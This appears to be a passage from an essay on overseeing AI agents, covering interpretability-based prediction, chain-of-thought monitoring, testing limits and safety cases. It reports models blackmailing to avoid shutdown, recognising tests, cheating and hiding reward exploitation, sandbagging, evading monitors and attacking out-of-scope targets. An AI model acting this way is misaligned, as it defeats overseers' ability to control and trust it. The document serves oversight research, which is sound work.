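| Nothing about the change except that it affects blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

(The figures in the second row come from a random search. The exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9.)

The last row matters most for oversight. If nobody can describe how the new situation differs from the old one, no amount of earlier good behaviour rules out any action. The third row concerns agents with the wrong goal, and both its numbers also fall to −1 if the observer can't assume any connection between the agent's own measure and the observed one.

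These limits allow for every model that fits the records, however contrived. Training tends to produce some of these models more than others, so an observer who knows which ones are likely can predict behaviour better. Forecasts of the maze agents' preferences from their training stages used this kind of knowledge. An observer can also gain it by examining the agent's internals.

### Reading a rule from attention patterns

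*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network's internals on familiar inputs can predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. One possible rule was to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also required the parentheses to nest properly, so that each closing one pairs with an earlier opening one. Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could learn either rule and classify every training string correctly.

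The networks had one, two or three layers, each with two or four attention heads, which control how much each earlier symbol contributes to the current calculation. The researchers also varied the random starting weights, the order of the data and the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that training doesn't maintain. Every network scored at least 99 per cent on new strings of the kind it was trained on.

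The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that weren't properly nested, such as ")(". The counting rule accepts all of these and the nesting rule rejects them. Some networks accepted nearly all of them, while others rejected most. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, but deeper ones could learn either. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in three-layer networks and less common in two-layer ones. Assuming that training favours the simpler rule would therefore have been a poor way to predict what a network learned, because which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network.

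#### A heuristic that came back

A third group of networks gave almost identical answers that fitted neither rule. They accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They did not use this heuristic on familiar strings, where it would have wrongly accepted half of the invalid strings and the networks were almost perfect.

Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic was left over from an earlier stage of training. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period when their answers to the unfamiliar strings matched the heuristic. On this account, training taught the networks to suppress the heuristic on familiar strings but did not push them to remove it. The heuristic survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which supports this explanation. An observer who knew what these networks had learned first could have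 better predicted what they might fall back on than one who knew only their final performance.

#### Heads that track nesting

To predict which rule a network followed, the researchers looked at its attention on familiar strings. The depth at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. In the string ( ) ) ( ) ( the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0. A properly nested string never has a negative depth, so an attention head that separates negative depths from the rest suggests the network is checking for nesting. The researchers counted a head as "hierarchical" if it made this separation cleanly on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both negative and non-negative depths.

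Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. This held within both the two-layer and the three-layer networks, and knowing whether a network had such a head improved the prediction even when the researchers already knew the training setup. The prediction used only familiar inputs, which is what an overseer needs.

The researchers then made every head pay equal attention to all earlier symbols. If the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, the networks should have become worse at applying it. This happened in networks with heads that always favoured negative depths. But most of the hierarchical heads were another type that favoured negative or non-negative depths according to the depth at the end of the string. Networks with these heads usually got better at rejecting badly nested strings after the change. The heads indicated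 that a network had learned the rule, but they didn't carry it out and even interfered with it. However, because the researchers changed all the heads at once, they couldn't isolate the effect of any one head.

Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only half a percentage point on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who had tried the edit only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention was unimportant. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work in familiar cases and fail in others.

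Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23 per cent stopped doing so on unfamiliar ones. An overseer who expected those heads to keep tracking depth would have been wrong, although the prediction about the whole network might still have held.

Successful edits, like those that redirected the Sokoban agent, remain the best evidence of how a network produces its behaviour. Li and colleagues show that an overseer can sometimes predict behaviour without that knowledge, using signs that needn't cause the behaviour. But they had 270 networks whose behaviour they could check, and they knew which two rules to look for. For a large language model, there may be only a handful of comparable systems, and nobody has a complete list of the rules it might have learned.

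### Concepts that a language model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way of looking for such rules without a list, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" translates activations in the middle of a model into words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it goes on to use them. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activations h alters the model's final layer, at the same position and at later ones:

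J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

J is an average over 1,000 prompts, so it captures what an activation generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one conversation. Multiplying the current activations by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the reading.

Each word corresponds to a direction in the layer, and only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The J-space seems to hold abstractions that many parts of the model share. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent.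 A fractured representation would instead need a separate version of the concept for each question.

#### What the lens found in tests

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario. The model, working as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

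The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments linked to testing, such as "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model remarked that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, but in most of the altered runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons. The 7 per cent rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real office, because the removed directions may do more than signal a test.

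Two further experiments used models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. One used MacDiarmid and colleagues' coding model, which had learned to cheat on its tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top readings as the model began its answer, while a normal model's readings contained essentially none. The signal weakened after safety training but didn't disappear. It was absent on subjects other than coding, so an overseer who examined only conversations on those subjects would have missed it.

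The lens already showed these words after the first stage, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet received any reward for it. The lens could therefore serve as an early warning. But the words may only reflect the documents' topic, and a model trained on warnings against cheating might give similar readings.

In the second experiment, researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its readings even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", but never among those of a normal model. The auditors knew to look for these words. Someone who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of 25, mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

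#### Detection and forecasting

These audits found signs of a disposition that researchers had already put in the model or seen in its behaviour. Forecasting is harder, because an auditor would have to use the internals alone to write down what a model will do in a new situation, and then test that prediction. No published audit of a large model appears to have done this by late 2026.

The nearest thing is a training experiment in the same study. If the model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts when uninterrupted. The researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted tasks, and removing the newly active concepts largely reversed the improvement. This confirms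 a prediction about the direction of a change, but not about its size or any particular decision.

An accurate reading can also lead to a wrong forecast. Gurnee and colleagues found pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, where Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one. They then began its answer with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings, so an observer might have expected the model to change course, but in 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option they had given it. When they began an answer with a factual error instead, it almost always corrected the error or stopped.

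The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and they note that a well-practised habit might bypass it. A model may therefore be unsafe even when the lens shows nothing alarming, though an alarming reading is still a reason for an overseer to investigate.

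### When written reasoning reveals less

Overseers more often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A second system, the monitor, reads this text along with the model's actions and looks for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes that it intends to.

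When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. The testers found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

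Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows the model's ability to do so, not its inclination. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical report on the model, as saying that the company's standard evaluations also show a decline. The post predicts that within a year, monitors of written reasoning will very probably be unable to do what companies now ask of them.

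A model can do only so much reasoning without writing it down, which limits what it can conceal. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that Astra still appears to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. That limit depends on how companies build their models. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

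#### Better behaviour or a weaker monitor

OpenAI also reported that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct. The two findings are difficult to interpret together, because the number of flags also falls when a monitor misses more misconduct. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite behaving no better.

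An overseer can separate these explanations by counting actions that leave a record regardless of what the model writes, such as copying a file it has no permission to read. The overseer can also plant known cases of misconduct and measure what share the monitor finds for each model. Without that share, a falling number of flags is weak evidence that misconduct has fallen.

OpenAI concludes that it needs to audit models in ways other than reading their reasoning, and it has begun to monitor their activations too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which simple classifiers check the activations continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events and alert people. The overseer then relies less on what the model writes, but the classifiers, like other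 probes, may fail on unfamiliar input.

### What a test can establish

If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For the 180 runs without blackmail, this limit would be 1.7 per cent, but the true limit is higher because the runs used only six different prompts. The calculation applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the tests did.

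Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests that resemble 99 per cent of its future jobs. Its failure rate on those jobs is probably below 0.1 per cent. The tests provide no evidence about the other 1 per cent of jobs. The agent might fail all of them, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 1.1 per cent. More tests of the same kind cannot bring this limit below 1 per cent. To lower it further, the overseer must either test the remaining jobs or have some reason to think the agent treats them like the others.

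#### Choosing which coincidences to break

An agent's abstractions can supply that reason and can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 16 objects always shared a cell during a corridor agent's training, and the agent steers by one of them. A tester who separated one object at a time from the rest might need 15 tests to find out which. If the tester instead puts eight objects to the agent's left and eight to its right, the direction of the agent's first step rules out half of them. Splitting the remaining eight, then four, then two identifies the object after four tests in total.

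This works only if the tester has the right 16 candidates and the agent follows a single object throughout. If the agent follows different objects depending on the colour of the walls, the tester has to repeat the four tests for each colour. Ten such conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so the tester would need 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tests. Real models can behave conditionally in this way, as did the fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers only when a prompt resembled their training data.

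The training data can supply candidates, because they show which features always occurred together. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, the data would have given a tester reason to try questions about fishing. Internals can add features that nobody noticed in the data, as when the lens revealed that a model was treating a scenario as fictional. Past failures are a third source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff who used a long-running model inside the company saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and then restored limited access.

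#### One property, two tests

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, adds that this sometimes happened even when the instructions made the scope explicit.

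The two results are compatible because the situations were different and the institute counted completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so Astra could have scored worse than Sol without attempting more attacks. But an overseer who had seen only one test would have predicted the wrong order for the two models on the other. People naturally treat "stays within scope" as one category, but neither test shows that Astra has a single abstraction corresponding to it. To find out, testers would have to vary the type of target, the difficulty of the task and the wording of the limits separately, and see which changes affect the result.

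Test results also don't automatically carry over to the next model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor had scored perfectly on this property in OpenAI's own test. The internal tests found the problem before the public had access, as an overseer would want, but they don't show how many problems of other kinds remain.

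#### The hardest coincidence to break

An agent that notices it is being tested may behave well only during tests, however varied they are. Futurum Group reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found Astra much more likely than Sol to recognise in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Astra also falsified data much less often. These differences could be unrelated, but the lower rate of falsification is weaker evidence of good character because Astra recognised evaluations more often.

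More realistic tests help, such as ones that replay real work with real tools. Editing the model's activations to remove its recognition of the test, as in the blackmail experiment, also helps if the edit doesn't disturb much else. Testers can also compare runs of the same test in which the model does and doesn't mention being tested. These methods only partly show how the model behaves outside tests. Records from ordinary use show this fully, but any harm they record has already happened, so early use has to be limited to settings where mistakes do little harm.

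### Deciding how much access to give

An overseer doesn't need to predict everything an agent will do. Bellot and colleagues' weaker standard, ruling out particular actions, is enough if those actions are the dangerous ones. Restricting the agent's access can also rule out actions. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a website, so nobody has to predict whether it would. An agent's access should therefore depend on the worst behaviour that the evidence leaves open, not the behaviour that seems most likely.

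OpenAI's practice in late 2026 partly follows this principle. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and relies more on alignment as the model gains access to more systems. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment, and requires a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next. In August it also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it studied smaller runs. The smaller runs are useful evidence only if they predict how the large one will turn out, and nobody has established this for language models.

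An agent should return to an earlier stage after some changes. Further training can alter what it groups together, even when the new data look harmless. New tools, longer jobs or a different harness create situations that earlier tests didn't cover. Contact with other agents does too, as the message board showed. Warning signs during use include an unfamiliar kind of task, unusually long reasoning, or an activation pattern unlike any that the monitors' developers studied. None of these proves that something is wrong, but each is a reason to rely less on earlier evidence.

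### What a safety case would have to show

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to justify such decisions in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

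For example, the document might claim that a coding agent won't send a company's private data outside the company's network. Thousands of test runs without a leak would support this claim only if the document also described how the company's systems differ from the test systems, because by the last row of Bellot and colleagues' limits, no action can be ruled out if that difference is unspecified. The document would also have to identify which features of the tests might have produced the good behaviour by coincidence, such as made-up customer names or the lack of an urgent deadline, and give results for tests without those features.

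If a safety case uses evidence from an agent's internals, it should include predictions that could have been wrong. Before running new tests, the auditors would record the result they expect from each one based on the internals, and the safety case would report how often they were right. An explanation they wrote after seeing the results would be much weaker evidence.

The argument must also cover the possibility that the forecast is wrong. Suppose the agent tries to send out data in 1 job out of 10,000, a monitor catches 90 per cent of attempts, and network restrictions block 99 per cent of the rest. If these safeguards fail independently, data will escape in 1 job out of 10 million. But if the agent tries only when it expects to get past the monitor, the monitor adds no protection and the rate is ten times higher. If the agent has also found a gap in the network restrictions, data will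 escape every time it tries. A safety case that multiplies such numbers has to show that one cause can't defeat several safeguards at once, which becomes harder as monitorability falls.

Finally, the safety case would have to state what would make it invalid, because the next round of fine-tuning may change the agent enough that the case no longer holds.
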